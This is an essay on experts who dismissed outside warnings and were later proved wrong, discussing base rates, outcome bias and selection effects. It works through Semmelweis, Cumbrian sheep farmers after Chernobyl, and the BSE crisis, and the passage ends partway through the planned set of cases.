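# When experts dismiss an outside warning and are later proved wrong

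## What counts as a mistaken dismissal

Experts regularly have to judge warnings from outside their field. A farmer, a parent, a patient or a scientist with different training says that something is dangerous, and the experts say it is not. Often the matter ends there. Sometimes the experts later have to accept that the warning was right, and a few of these cases have become standard examples in arguments about how far the public should trust experts. These arguments are largely about how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a warning, and whether anyone could have known at the time.

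The record on settled science is good. In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Vickers (2022) argues that a claim will last if the scientific community behind it is large, international and diverse and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a fact. He finds no claim in the history of science that passed this test and later fell. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a rougher count in *How Common Are Science Failures?*, a 2014 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He looked for cases since 1900 in which a whole field had stubbornly refused a correct view that a large group outside it was pressing, and found three: Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko, Freudian psychoanalysis and behaviourism. Assuming fifty important fields with five big theories each, he got a failure rate of 3 in 250, or 1.2%, which he raised to 3.6% to allow for failures nobody has noticed yet. The numbers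 of fields and theories are guesses, so the figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

Warnings rarely concern matters this settled. A ministry or committee often has to answer a question that a handful of people have studied for a few months, and its spokesmen can sound as firm as if they had a 95% consensus behind them. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman advises laypeople to treat a head count of experts as good evidence if each has examined the data separately and remains open to contrary findings, and as poor evidence if they mostly rely on one another.

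### Four outcomes

A *warning* is a public claim that something is or will be harmful. An *outsider* is someone without standing in the field generally considered responsible for the question, such as a sheep farmer or a physicist who writes about infection. A *dismissal* is a judgement by recognised experts or their institutions that a warning needs neither action nor further study. An expert who says "probably not, but we are checking" has not dismissed the warning.

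A *reversal* happens when the field or institution that dismissed a warning later accepts, because of evidence, that the warning was at least partly right. An *upheld dismissal* is a dismissal that later evidence supported. A *false alarm* is a warning that later evidence showed to be wrong, whether or not anyone acted on it.

| | The warning was right | The warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts dismissed it** | Mistaken dismissal, which ends in a reversal if the field comes round | Upheld dismissal |
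| **Experts accepted it** | Warning heeded | False alarm, acted on |

Many warnings can't be placed in any of these categories yet because there isn't enough evidence. A warning that people heeded can also look like a false alarm afterwards, because they acted in time to prevent the harm.

### False, unreasonable, harmful

People who call a dismissal mistaken may mean that it was false, that it was unreasonable given the evidence at the time, or that it did harm. One of these can be true without the others. The BSE Inquiry, which began in 1998, examined Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease. Its report credited the government scientist John Wilesmith with quickly tracing the disease to infected feed. He had also concluded that the infection came from scrapie, an old disease of sheep, which suggested that people could not catch BSE. The Independent reported that the inquiry judged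 that deduction "reasonable, but wrong".

Judging a decision separately from its result takes effort, because a bad result affects how people see the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 people instead of 20. Each person saw a medical decision with either a good or a bad outcome. Those who saw the good outcome rated the same decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, a large gap for a psychology experiment. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, though this estimate is less precise because there were fewer of them. Anyone who judges a past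 dismissal already knows the outcome, and has to reconstruct the evidence the experts had at the time.

The harm from a dismissal depends on what people do next. In the eighteenth century the naval physician James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, and only the two who got citrus fruit recovered. The British Navy took more than forty years to act on this result (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025, *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*). Two recovered sailors are thin evidence, and an admiral could fairly have wanted more. But he could easily have got it by giving lemons to another dozen men, and the delay left crews exposed to a deadly disease.

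### When the official line changes without new evidence

Institutions also change position under pressure, which doesn't show who was right. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* describes how this happened with American advice on mammograms, the X-ray screening for breast cancer. In 1989 national recommendations told women to start screening at 40. In 1992 a large Canadian trial found that screening women in their forties did not reduce deaths, and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) stopped promoting it for that age group. A consensus conference in 1997 again concluded that the data did not support screening women in their forties. Critics called the statement a death sentence for thousands of women, Congress voted 98–0 to order the institute to back the screening, and the institute gave way. Someone who tracked only official positions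 would count this as a win for the critics, although the evidence had not moved in their favour.

Soviet genetics is the extreme case. In 1948 the authorities declared the whole subject a "bourgeois pseudoscience" and removed geneticists from their posts, then quietly dropped the policy about twenty years later. The 1948 decision had nothing to do with evidence, and counting it as a reversal would mean treating Lysenko as an outsider who was proved right.

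### The selection effect

Most people know this subject through its famous cases, and in nearly all of those the outsider turned out to be right. The political scientist Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed what goes wrong when a researcher studies only cases with the result that needs explaining. In her example, scholars had looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had all grown fast, and noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour. Many concluded that repressing workers helps an economy grow.

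Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression, from 1 for free unions and legal strikes to 4 for unions that were illegal or wholly under government control, or for severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly reversed. Slow-growing countries, which researchers had overlooked, repressed their workers just as often.

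Vindicated outsiders tend to have been stubborn, sure of themselves and mocked, but so were many people who were wrong. In Scientific American's *How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio says of those who compare themselves to Galileo, "Most of the time those people are wrong."

The famous cases are often exaggerated, too. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Alexander checked the first ten names on a viral list of ridiculed geniuses and found that about a third fit the description. The geologist J Harlen Bretz did endure decades of scorn for saying that a huge flood had carved the scablands of Washington State. Some thesis examiners doubted the work of the chemist Svante Arrhenius, also on the list, but leading chemists were soon competing to work with him.

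### What happened to Semmelweis

Ignaz Semmelweis is the stock example of the wronged outsider. In the usual telling, he was a young doctor at Vienna's General Hospital in the 1840s. Childbed fever, an infection that women catch around the time of birth, was killing several times as many mothers in the division that trained medical students as in the one that trained midwives. Semmelweis realised that the students were coming to the ward from dissecting corpses. In May 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply. His colleagues scoffed, the hospital let him go in 1849, the washing lapsed and deaths rose again. He died in an asylum in 1865, about fifteen years before germ theory proved him right.

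Historians have rejected much of this account. Semmelweis was hardly an outsider, since he was an obstetrician in the hospital's own maternity clinic and assistant to its professor, Johann Klein.

The washing did not clearly lapse either. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) re-examines the death figures. While Semmelweis supervised the washing, 142 of 6,495 women died, or 2.19%. Over the next four years and nine months, under his successor Carl Braun, 66 more women died than expected at that rate. A return to the 1846 rate of 13.69% would have meant about 2,200 more deaths than expected. Braun wrote that he enforced the washing strictly.

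Lynøe and colleagues are more critical of him. They describe a half-hearted routine and point to 1854, when 9.1% of the women in the division died. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Jadraque and Carter's figures stop at the end of 1853, apart from a rate of about 2% for 1858. The high death rate in 1854 could mean that the staff had grown careless, or that an outbreak occurred despite the washing, as happened to Semmelweis in the autumn of 1847.

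Braun opposed Semmelweis's theory that childbed fever had a single cause, decaying animal matter. Semmelweis eventually wrote that cause into his definition of the disease, but doctors of the time thought of a disease as a set of symptoms that many things could cause. Braun's textbook listed thirty causes of childbed fever. Infection from corpses was number 28, and he gave it nearly a third of the discussion. He could therefore insist on clean hands and reject the single-cause theory without contradicting himself.

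Critics also objected to the evidence. Lynøe and colleagues argue that Semmelweis's allies went public too early, with results from only the last seven months of 1847. Deaths averaged 3.04% in that period, against a reported 5.6% in the five months before, and a sceptic could put the fall down to ordinary variation. (The 5.6% probably rests on a misprint in the table of births; the true figure was nearer 7.8%.) Bad timing cannot fully explain the dismissal, though, because much better figures came out soon afterwards. In *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, Kadar and Croft (2020) translated an article from April 1849 by Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic. Wieger reported 45 deaths in 1848, compared with 238 to 521 in each of the years before the washing began. An editorial writer in a Paris medical journal read this but was still not persuaded. He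 wrote that deaths had fallen after the washing started, but that epidemics of childbed fever come and go, and something else might have caused the fall. Klein had the same objection.

Explanations that blame Semmelweis's character have not held up well. Jadraque and Carter cite colleagues who remembered him as genial when he was young, and think it more likely that he got caught in a fight between Klein and the younger professors, who were using his results against Klein. Some of the legend is invented. Barron Lerner notes in *Searching for Semmelweis* that a museum exhibition credited Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, with a tribute to Semmelweis that he never paid. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, the philosopher Tulodziecki (2013) argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers suppose, so his rejection is not very puzzling. Kadar and Croft reply that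 he never published the series of changing theories that she says he published.

Semmelweis's critics were wrong on the main point, because doctors' hands were carrying the infection, but they were right to doubt that decaying matter explained every case. It is harder to judge whether they were unreasonable. The Paris writer's logic was sound within its limits, and nobody yet had the statistics to test it. But the hospital assigned women to the two divisions by the day of the week, so an epidemic that came and went by itself should have struck both. Semmelweis had used that comparison from the start, and his critics had no good answer to it. At least up to 1853, the rejection led to far fewer deaths in Vienna than people commonly believe.

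### Why the base rate matters

The *base rate* is the share of all dismissed warnings that turn out to be right. It is the probability that a particular warning is right before anyone knows anything about it. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, such as a feature of the warning. It multiplies the starting odds that the warning is right by how many times more often that feature appears among right warnings than among wrong ones.

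Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 warnings, 50 of which are right. Suppose also that the outsider had measurements the experts lacked in 60% of the right warnings and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 30 right warnings and 190 wrong ones share this feature, so about 14% of the warnings with it are right, compared with under 3% of those without it (20 of 780). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the selection effect. Someone who had studied only the 50 right warnings would have found the feature in most of them and might easily have taken it as a sign that a warning is right, without ever seeing the 190 wrong warnings that share it.

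If 200 of the 1,000 warnings were right and nothing else changed, the feature would appear in 120 right warnings and 160 wrong ones, so a warning that had it would be right 43% of the time. The increase comes entirely from the higher base rate, because the feature is as informative as before. Combining features can also raise the probability. At the original 5% base rate, a second, equally informative feature would raise it from 14% to 32% if the two were independent. In practice they seldom are, since an outsider who has measurements is also more likely to have scientific training.

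A low probability does not by itself justify dismissing a warning. When a warning has a 14% chance of being right, describes a grave harm and could be checked with few resources, experts can be correct that it is probably false and still be wrong to say it needs no further study.

### The choice of cases

Six cases follow. In four, the experts had to reverse themselves, at least in part: over radioactive fallout on the Cumbrian hills, the safety of British beef, surgery on newborn babies without pain relief, and the airborne spread of COVID-19. The dismissal held up in the other two, which were the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The outsiders range from hill farmers and parents to scientists with strong credentials in a neighbouring field. Each case has a settled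 or mostly settled outcome and a good enough record from the time to show what the experts knew when they decided. The two upheld dismissals are included because, as Geddes argues, a feature found in all six cases cannot distinguish a good warning from a bad one. The cases were chosen to suit this comparison, so the four-to-two split does not show how often warnings turn out to be true. Estimating that rate requires a count of true and false warnings, which two groups of researchers have attempted.

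## Cumbrian sheep farmers and fallout from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. The radioactive cloud reached Britain on 2 May. Heavy rain that weekend washed radioactive caesium from the cloud onto the western uplands, including the fells of Cumbria in north-west England, where sheep graze on unfenced hillsides. Cumbrian hill farmers live by selling each spring's lambs in late summer and autumn, before the valley grass runs out.

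On 4 June 1986 the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food told Parliament that caesium levels in Cumbrian livestock were generally low. It had found higher readings in some hill sheep, but said these were not ready for slaughter and that "no specific action is required at present" (Hansard, *Written Answers To Questions*, 1986). The ministry also promised to keep monitoring, so this was not yet strictly a dismissal. Two weeks later its own tests found lambs with high readings coming onto the market.

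On 20 June the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales for 21 days. The order covered every sheep in the two areas, whatever its radiation reading. It was meant to stop the sale of lamb above the internationally recommended limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Jopling assured the Commons that the levels "will diminish before the animals are marketed" (Hansard, 1986). Brynmor John, replying for the opposition, said he understood that the contamination might continue for many years, but Jopling did not respond to the point.

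In early July he reported an "encouraging reduction" in parts of the Cumbrian area, according to Hansard. On 24 July he released about 280 more holdings there, 150 of them with sheep, and kept the restrictions on the rest with no end date. Across the United Kingdom the controls eventually covered about 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. The controls on the last eight Cumbrian farms ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

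Farmers in the restricted areas could still sell their sheep. An inspector checked each live animal with a radiation monitor and dyed any that failed, and nobody could slaughter a marked sheep for three months. Buyers paid very little for marked sheep. Lowland farmers bought them, let them lose their caesium on clean pasture and sold them at a good profit. Officials had advised the hill farmers to keep their lambs, saying that contamination levels would soon drop. Those who took the advice used up scarce grass, and some lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

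### Clay and peat

The forecast of a quick recovery came from research on clay soils. When caesium lands on pasture, sheep eat some of it with the grass and rain washes the rest into the ground. Clay minerals in the soil then bind it, so roots cannot take it up and the next growth of grass is clean. Lambs that eat the clean grass gradually lose the caesium already in their bodies. In this model, sheep are contaminated only once. Walling and colleagues, who studied the fallout over the River Severn basin, also wrote that in most circumstances clay minerals quickly adsorb caesium-137 and hold it strongly.

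The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays chemically mobile. Roots draw it up into new grass, and sheep grazing the same hillside take in more of it each season. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, is the main study of the case and explains how the scientists missed this. They had studied how deep material leaches in upland peat and how the soil erodes, but had not measured whether caesium stayed available to plants. They assumed that what was true of clay also held for peat. Experts in other fields have misapplied sound general models in the same way, but here the scientists found the mistake only after about two years of persistently high readings.

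No one could have detected the error from the encouraging figures of July 1986, because contamination was likely to fall at first on either soil as rain rinsed the leaves. The difference between the soils showed up later. Horrill and Howard (1991), in *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, tried to fit the usual curve for farm crops, an exponential decay in which the same fraction disappears in each period. A power curve or a double exponential, both of which allow a fast drop followed by a long, slow decline, fitted the later readings better.

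The model was right in some places. *A comparison of 1986 and 1987 caesium activities of vegetation* (Beresford, Adamson and Howard, 1987) reported that, after a year, caesium in the vegetation had fallen to less than 30% of its 1986 level at most of the sites resampled in and around the restricted part of west Cumbria. *Post-Chernobyl surveys of radiocaesium in soil, vegetation, wildlife and fungi* (Chaplow, Beresford and Barnett, 2015) later reported that the sites with the smallest decline had organic soils such as peat. The average would have shown roughly the promised recovery, while the farms on the worst ground stayed under restriction.

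Ecologists later told Wynne that they had understood the problem in 1986 and warned the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advisory bodies had ignored them. Wynne treats the question of who knew what as unresolved. If the ecologists' account is accurate, specialists in a neighbouring field were right about the soil from the start.

### What the farmers knew

In Wynne's account, the farmers knew how sheep behave on a fell, where they graze, how little grass the valleys have, and how much conditions differ between farms, even within a small valley. They did not predict that caesium would stay mobile in peat and had no means of measuring it, though popular versions of the story often credit them with seeing through the scientists' model of the soil.

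Officials told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, so that the level of caesium they had taken in on the fell tops could fall. One farmer said that the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days". Hill farmers ration that grass because the breeding ewes depend on it and overgrazing in one year damages the next year's lamb crop. Another official expected levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed, and mentioned straw, but a farmer said no sheep would look at it.

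The scientists also averaged their figures over large areas, while the farmers insisted that each farm was different. In the summer of 1988 a helicopter survey for the ministry took more than 1,800 measurements over 45,000 hectares. Sanderson and Scott (1989), in *Aerial Radiometric Survey in West Cumbria 1988*, found that caesium levels varied considerably across the area, which supports the farmers' claim.

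The best-known clash was over a field trial to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, on the fell would keep the caesium out of the grass. Scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different concentrations of bentonite and tested them at intervals against sheep on untreated plots. The farmers objected that sheep used to open fell would lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, but according to Wynne, they later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

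The evidence for that last step is weaker than retellings suggest. Wynne notes that the scientists' 1989 paper on the trial recorded the weight loss but suggested that the bentonite might have caused it, without considering the fences. Sheep on the untreated plots had a fence but no bentonite, so they could have helped to settle the question, but Wynne does not say how they fared. The farmers were right that the sheep would lose weight, and their explanation is plausible. The scientists could have checked it in a few weeks by fencing a small flock on untreated ground.

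### The Sellafield suspicion

Many farmers also suspected that some or all of the caesium had not come from Chernobyl. The restricted farms formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear fuel reprocessing site on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there had caught fire and spread radioactive material over much the same fells, and the authorities had kept many of the details secret. Farmers pointed out that steam from the plant's cooling towers met the hills just where the readings were highest.

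Scientists had a good test for whether the caesium in the lambs came from Chernobyl or Sellafield. Nuclear reactors produce two radioactive forms of caesium: caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, and caesium-134, which does so in about two (Wynne's paper gives less than one, which is too short). Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134. In older material the caesium-134 has mostly decayed, and a typical Sellafield sample had a ratio of about ten to one. On the day of the ban, Jopling told the Commons that the ratio in the lambs matched Chernobyl and was "not characteristic of anything to do with Sellafield".

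The same test also works on a mixture of old and new fallout. Suppose a soil sample from 1986 contained 400 units of caesium-137 and 100 of caesium-134. By then, caesium-134 from the 1957 fire had halved about fourteen times and was almost gone, so the 100 units must be recent. If they came from Chernobyl, they arrived with about 200 units of caesium-137, and the other 200 units are older.

Chaplow and colleagues report that scientists measured the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 in three areas in the south-west corner of the restricted zone in 1989 and 1990, and found that 30–60% of the caesium-137 predated Chernobyl. Most of this older caesium came from nuclear weapons tests and the Windscale fire. The ratio cannot show how much came from each, because fallout from both had lost its caesium-134. In July 1989 the government stated that British nuclear sites had added a negligible amount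 to the soil, except for the 1957 fire, which had significantly raised levels in Cumbria (Hansard, 1989).

The farmers were partly right. Chernobyl had caused the emergency, and the lambs of June 1986 had probably eaten mostly fresh fallout from the surface of the grass, which would explain why their caesium ratio pointed so clearly to Chernobyl. But the ground under them also held caesium from the nearby Sellafield plant, which officials had left out of their assurances. The surveys do not support the idea that steam from the towers was a major source.

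Measurements of the older caesium might also have exposed the error about peat. Chaplow and colleagues report that grass on these fells took up the old caesium about as readily as the new, so caesium that had lain there for decades was still reaching the sheep's food. Anyone who had followed the 1957 fallout on the high fells could have seen this before 1986. The farmers asked the ministry for such measurements, but it sent them a document with only later data, and then figures for the lowland coastal strip. Some farmers concluded that the ministry was hiding the results, and others that it had never taken the measurements.

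### Wynne's study

Almost everything people repeat about the farmers comes from Wynne. He and his colleagues did more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers, farmers' wives, ministry officials, scientists and others, and went back to several of them to see whether their views had changed. Peter and Jean Williams did most of the interviewing, and Wynne joined them about a dozen times. The team also attended public meetings and livestock markets. Wynne returned to the case in a 1996 chapter, *May the sheep safely graze*, on the divide between expert and lay knowledge.

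Wynne's method suits his main question, why the farmers stopped believing the scientists. He argues that people judge a scientific statement by the institution that issues it, including its past conduct, and that the farmers felt the experts treated farming skills as worthless. The method provides weaker evidence on who was right about what. The team transcribed only the parts of each tape that were relevant to the study, and Wynne writes of "many" or "most" farmers without giving counts. He quotes farmers at length and scientists hardly at all. The interviews also took place after the three-week forecast had failed, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly.

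Critics have disputed Wynne's interpretation more than the facts. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, accepted that the model was false and the field experiment ill-conceived, but doubted that describing farmers and scientists as defending their "social identities" added much. Durant (2008) objected that Wynne portrays ordinary people as able to reflect on their own position and experts as unable to. Wynne replied that this ability depends on power, because people have more reason to examine their assumptions when a decision is imposed on them than when they impose it.

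His own material also shows that the farmers were more guarded in public than the image of plain-speaking rebels suggests. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they kept their suspicions about the plant out of media interviews. Much of what later writers call the farmers' warning was said privately to researchers.

### Laypeople or uncertified experts?

The case became a standard argument for listening to the public on technical questions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that it supports a much narrower conclusion. They see the dispute as one between two groups of experts, because the farmers were a small group whose knowledge of hill sheep was as specialised as any scientist's. Though they had no certificates, the farmers "were not 'lay' anything".

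Collins and Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough skill to add something to a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who work in it. The farmers had contributory expertise in sheep but could not talk to the scientists in the scientists' terms. The scientists could have learned to talk to the farmers instead, since only one side needs to understand the other for their knowledge to be combined. Failing that, a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist could have put the farmers' objections in a form the ministry would take seriously.

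A thought experiment separates the farmers' knowledge from their rights as owners. If a group of London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat just before the accident and hired the farmers to run them, the financiers would have owned the sheep and had a stake in any decision about them, but they would have had nothing to teach the scientists. Collins and Evans would give every citizen a say on political matters and reserve the technical discussion for people with relevant experience, certified or not. Scientists from unrelated fields would count as members of the public.

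Wynne first answered Collins and Evans in 2003. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (2008), a later reply to Durant, he denies ever claiming that "publics know better than scientists". He says his main concern was who decides what the question is, not expertise, and he thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide. Collins and Evans treat the choice of question as politics, which other institutions can handle. Wynne thinks it cannot be separated so neatly, because official science starts from a question already chosen. In Cumbria the ministry asked when lamb would fall below 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Farmers also needed to know whether waiting would ruin next year's flock, and why nobody had checked the fells after 1957.

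Wynne differs less from Collins and Evans over facts than their heated exchange suggests, since he agrees that trained scientists know more about the technical questions in their own field. Collins and Evans offer the more useful advice for judging whether a warning is true. They suggest asking what the outsider has worked with that the experts have not. By that test, a hill farmer's objection to fencing sheep deserves a lot of weight, and his theory about cooling towers deserves little. But the test would have missed the farmers' request for old measurements from the fells, which took no special knowledge of sheep or caesium and addressed the weakest point in the official case.

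## Mad cow disease and the safety of British beef

In November 1986, with the sheep restrictions still in force in Cumbria, the Ministry of Agriculture's veterinary laboratory identified a new disease in cattle. Affected cows became nervous, staggered and died, and their brains were full of tiny holes. Vets named it bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), and the newspapers called it mad cow disease. The infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. BSE spread because manufacturers put the ground-up remains of infected cattle into cattle feed. People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD), which destroys the brain and is always fatal. Symptoms take years to appear. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts the average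 delay at about 12 years among the most susceptible people.

### The Southwood report

In June 1988 the government set up an independent working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. The other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist, and none of the four specialised in this group of diseases. The minister banned the suspect feed for cattle and sheep that July, before the working party had made any recommendation. The working party's *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, usually called the Southwood report, came out in February 1989 and judged the risk to people remote.

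That judgement rested mainly on the mistaken theory that BSE was scrapie in cattle. British sheep had had scrapie for over 200 years, and nobody had found evidence that people caught it. But laboratory work had already shown that passing such an agent through a new species can change which animals it infects, so the record with sheep was weaker evidence about beef than it seemed. The working party also expected cattle to be a "dead end host" and forecast 17,000 to 20,000 cattle cases in all, but Britain has since recorded more than 180,000.

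The members still advised the government to destroy cattle suspected of having BSE, keep brain, spinal cord and similar offal out of baby food, and watch for changes in human CJD. They also warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they had misjudged the risk. Their opinion was provisional and came with a plan for checking it, so it was not yet a dismissal.

### How the caveat disappeared

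In March 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, summarised the Southwood report's findings for Parliament and passed on its caveat, though "extremely serious" became "serious" (Hansard, 10 March 1989). The next month the Labour MP Ron Davies asked about the danger from eating cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The junior minister Donald Thompson replied that the report had found it most unlikely that BSE would have any implications for human health (Hansard, 4 April 1989). He left out the caveat and did not address the question. Destroying visibly sick animals did not protect people from infected ones that looked healthy, and because BSE takes years to show, most infected cattle would look healthy at slaughter.

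In June 1989 the government addressed this gap by announcing a ban on brain, spinal cord and several other cattle organs in all human food, which took effect that November. The ban went further than Southwood had advised and was probably the most important protection the public got. But when MacGregor announced it to MPs (Hansard, 13 June 1989), he called it "a matter of extreme prudence", after reminding them that the working party regarded the risk as remote.

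In May 1990 vets reported a spongiform encephalopathy in a pet cat, which suggested that cattle could pass the disease to other species after all. The new agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The government's chief medical officer declared that everyone could safely eat British beef. Officials who said this generally meant beef from which slaughterhouses had removed the dangerous organs. Most of the public, and apparently some of the people who were supposed to remove the organs, took it to mean that BSE could not harm them. Inspectors who made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995 found widespread lapses.

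The working party had itself softened its message in at least one place. Manufacturers used cattle materials to make some vaccines, and members worried that these could transmit BSE. Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reported Southwood's admission that the working party had played this down in its published report, saying only that the risks "appeared remote". It feared that a stronger warning would scare people away from vaccination and lead to deaths. This was a serious reason, because the diseases that vaccines prevent were a known danger and BSE in vaccines was a speculative one. But readers could not tell that the working party had chosen "remote" partly to avoid alarm, and ministers went on to use the word as a purely scientific estimate.

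On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that doctors had identified a new form of CJD in ten young people. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. The surveillance unit that spotted the cluster had been set up because Southwood's group had asked for human cases to be monitored. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days of Dorrell's statement.

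### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The ministry was responsible both for supporting farming and the food trade and for helping keep food safe. These duties conflicted over BSE, because almost any statement about a danger to people would damage beef sales and exports. In the first half of 1987 officials restricted information about the new disease, which slowed the gathering of data on how far it had spread. The ministry also paid farmers only half the value of a slaughtered animal that proved to have BSE, which gave them a reason to sell sick cattle quickly. It raised the payment to full value in 1990.

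The BSE Inquiry, chaired by Lord Phillips, sat for 30 months and reported in October 2000. It found that a campaign of reassurance had misled people and that officials habitually treated Southwood's provisional opinion as settled science. It did not find a conspiracy or a ministry policy of favouring producers over consumers, and it concluded that the government had believed the risk was remote and so had not lied about BSE. The Independent quoted the inquiry's explanation of why people who understood the potential risk still moved slowly: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

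Southwood was harsher about the ministry. In *'Too secret...too late'*, an article for Times Higher Education, he judged it too optimistic and too ready to take a "soft" line with industry. He wrote that this led to secrecy, a late start, too much research kept in-house and over-optimistic readings of scientific advice. Both verdicts can be right, since an institution can lean towards an industry without a policy of doing so, by accepting good news more readily than bad.

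The inquiry concluded that uncertainty can justify action and that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public. The second lesson applies to Southwood's group as well as to ministers. Fear of panic had shaped the wording at every stage, and many people felt betrayed when the bad news came in 1996. Britain had moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency earlier in 2000, and it abolished the ministry the following year. The European Environment Agency later included BSE in its case studies of early warnings.

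### Richard Lacey and other dissenters

Several people had warned the public before 1990. In June 1988 Tim Holt, a young doctor, and Julie Phillips, a dietitian, pointed out in the BMJ that manufacturers were putting cattle brain into food and that it might carry the infection. The neuropathologist Helen Grant pressed to keep brain out of food. These warnings were limited in scope, and the government largely adopted their cheap remedy in its 1989 offal ban.

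The best-known dissenter was Richard Lacey, professor of clinical microbiology at Leeds University. He was a specialist from another field who had not done research on spongiform diseases. He came to national attention in 1990, when he suggested that BSE could cause CJD and, according to his obituary in the trade magazine Meat Management, called for the slaughter of all infected herds. A Commons committee that year accused him of drawing sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence.

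Times Higher Education reported that Lacey's campaign drew considerable animosity from the food industry, which withdrew support for projects at his university. In *Uncowed bearer of bad news*, Hodges described how farmers near Lacey's home daubed "BSE" on his walls in blue paint. Lacey and his family had not eaten beef since 1989.

His central claim was right, and he had a good reply to the most common objection, that hardly anyone had died. These diseases typically have long incubation periods, so the lack of human cases in 1990 showed very little. Later estimates support him. In the model by Roberts and colleagues, human exposure peaked in 1989, and incubation times averaged 12.06 years with a standard deviation of 3.41. On that distribution, only about one in 800 of the people infected in 1989 who eventually fell ill would have done so within five years.

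Lacey's forecasts varied widely, and most were far too high. According to a 1996 profile in The Independent, he said BSE could cause "5 million" deaths. The neurologist Peter Behan, who generally sympathised with Lacey on BSE, told the newspaper that Lacey had "overestimated the thing". In March 1998, Farmers Weekly's *Lacey to give evidence at BSE inquiry* (1998) cited an earlier warning of 500,000 cases. That same week Lacey (1998), in *Science has failed to deliver the facts*, warned that 18 million people could fall ill. But he also told Hodges that there could be "hundreds, if not thousands, of cases", and the bottom of that range is close to what happened.

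Britain has had 178 cases of variant CJD, out of 232 worldwide, according to Roberts and colleagues. Cases peaked in 2000, and the last British patient died in 2016. Lacey's figure of 500,000 was about 2,800 times too high, and his figure of 18 million was about 100,000 times too high.

### Right in kind, wrong in size

Lacey was right that the harm was real and roughly right about how it would come about, but he was badly wrong about its size. Ministers were wrong to tell people that beef would not make them ill, but the risk to a single beef eater did turn out to be remote. The 178 cases in a population of about 57 million amount to roughly one person in 320,000.

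Nobody could have known the eventual toll in 1990. It depended on how many people had eaten infected tissue, how many of them were genetically susceptible, how easily the disease crossed from cattle to people, and how many would live long enough to develop it. There was almost no evidence on how easily it crossed to people. About 40% of the population, or 23 million people, had the susceptible genotype. Roberts and colleagues attribute about 174 cases in this group to diet, or roughly one in 130,000. If the rate had been one in 1,000, the toll would have been 23,000.

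Epidemiologists could not predict the final number of human cases with much precision from the first ones. In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated in Nature that the total could be from 75 to 80,000. In 2000, in the same journal, Azra Ghani and colleagues found that the deaths up to then were consistent with 63 to 136,000 cases among people with the susceptible genotype.

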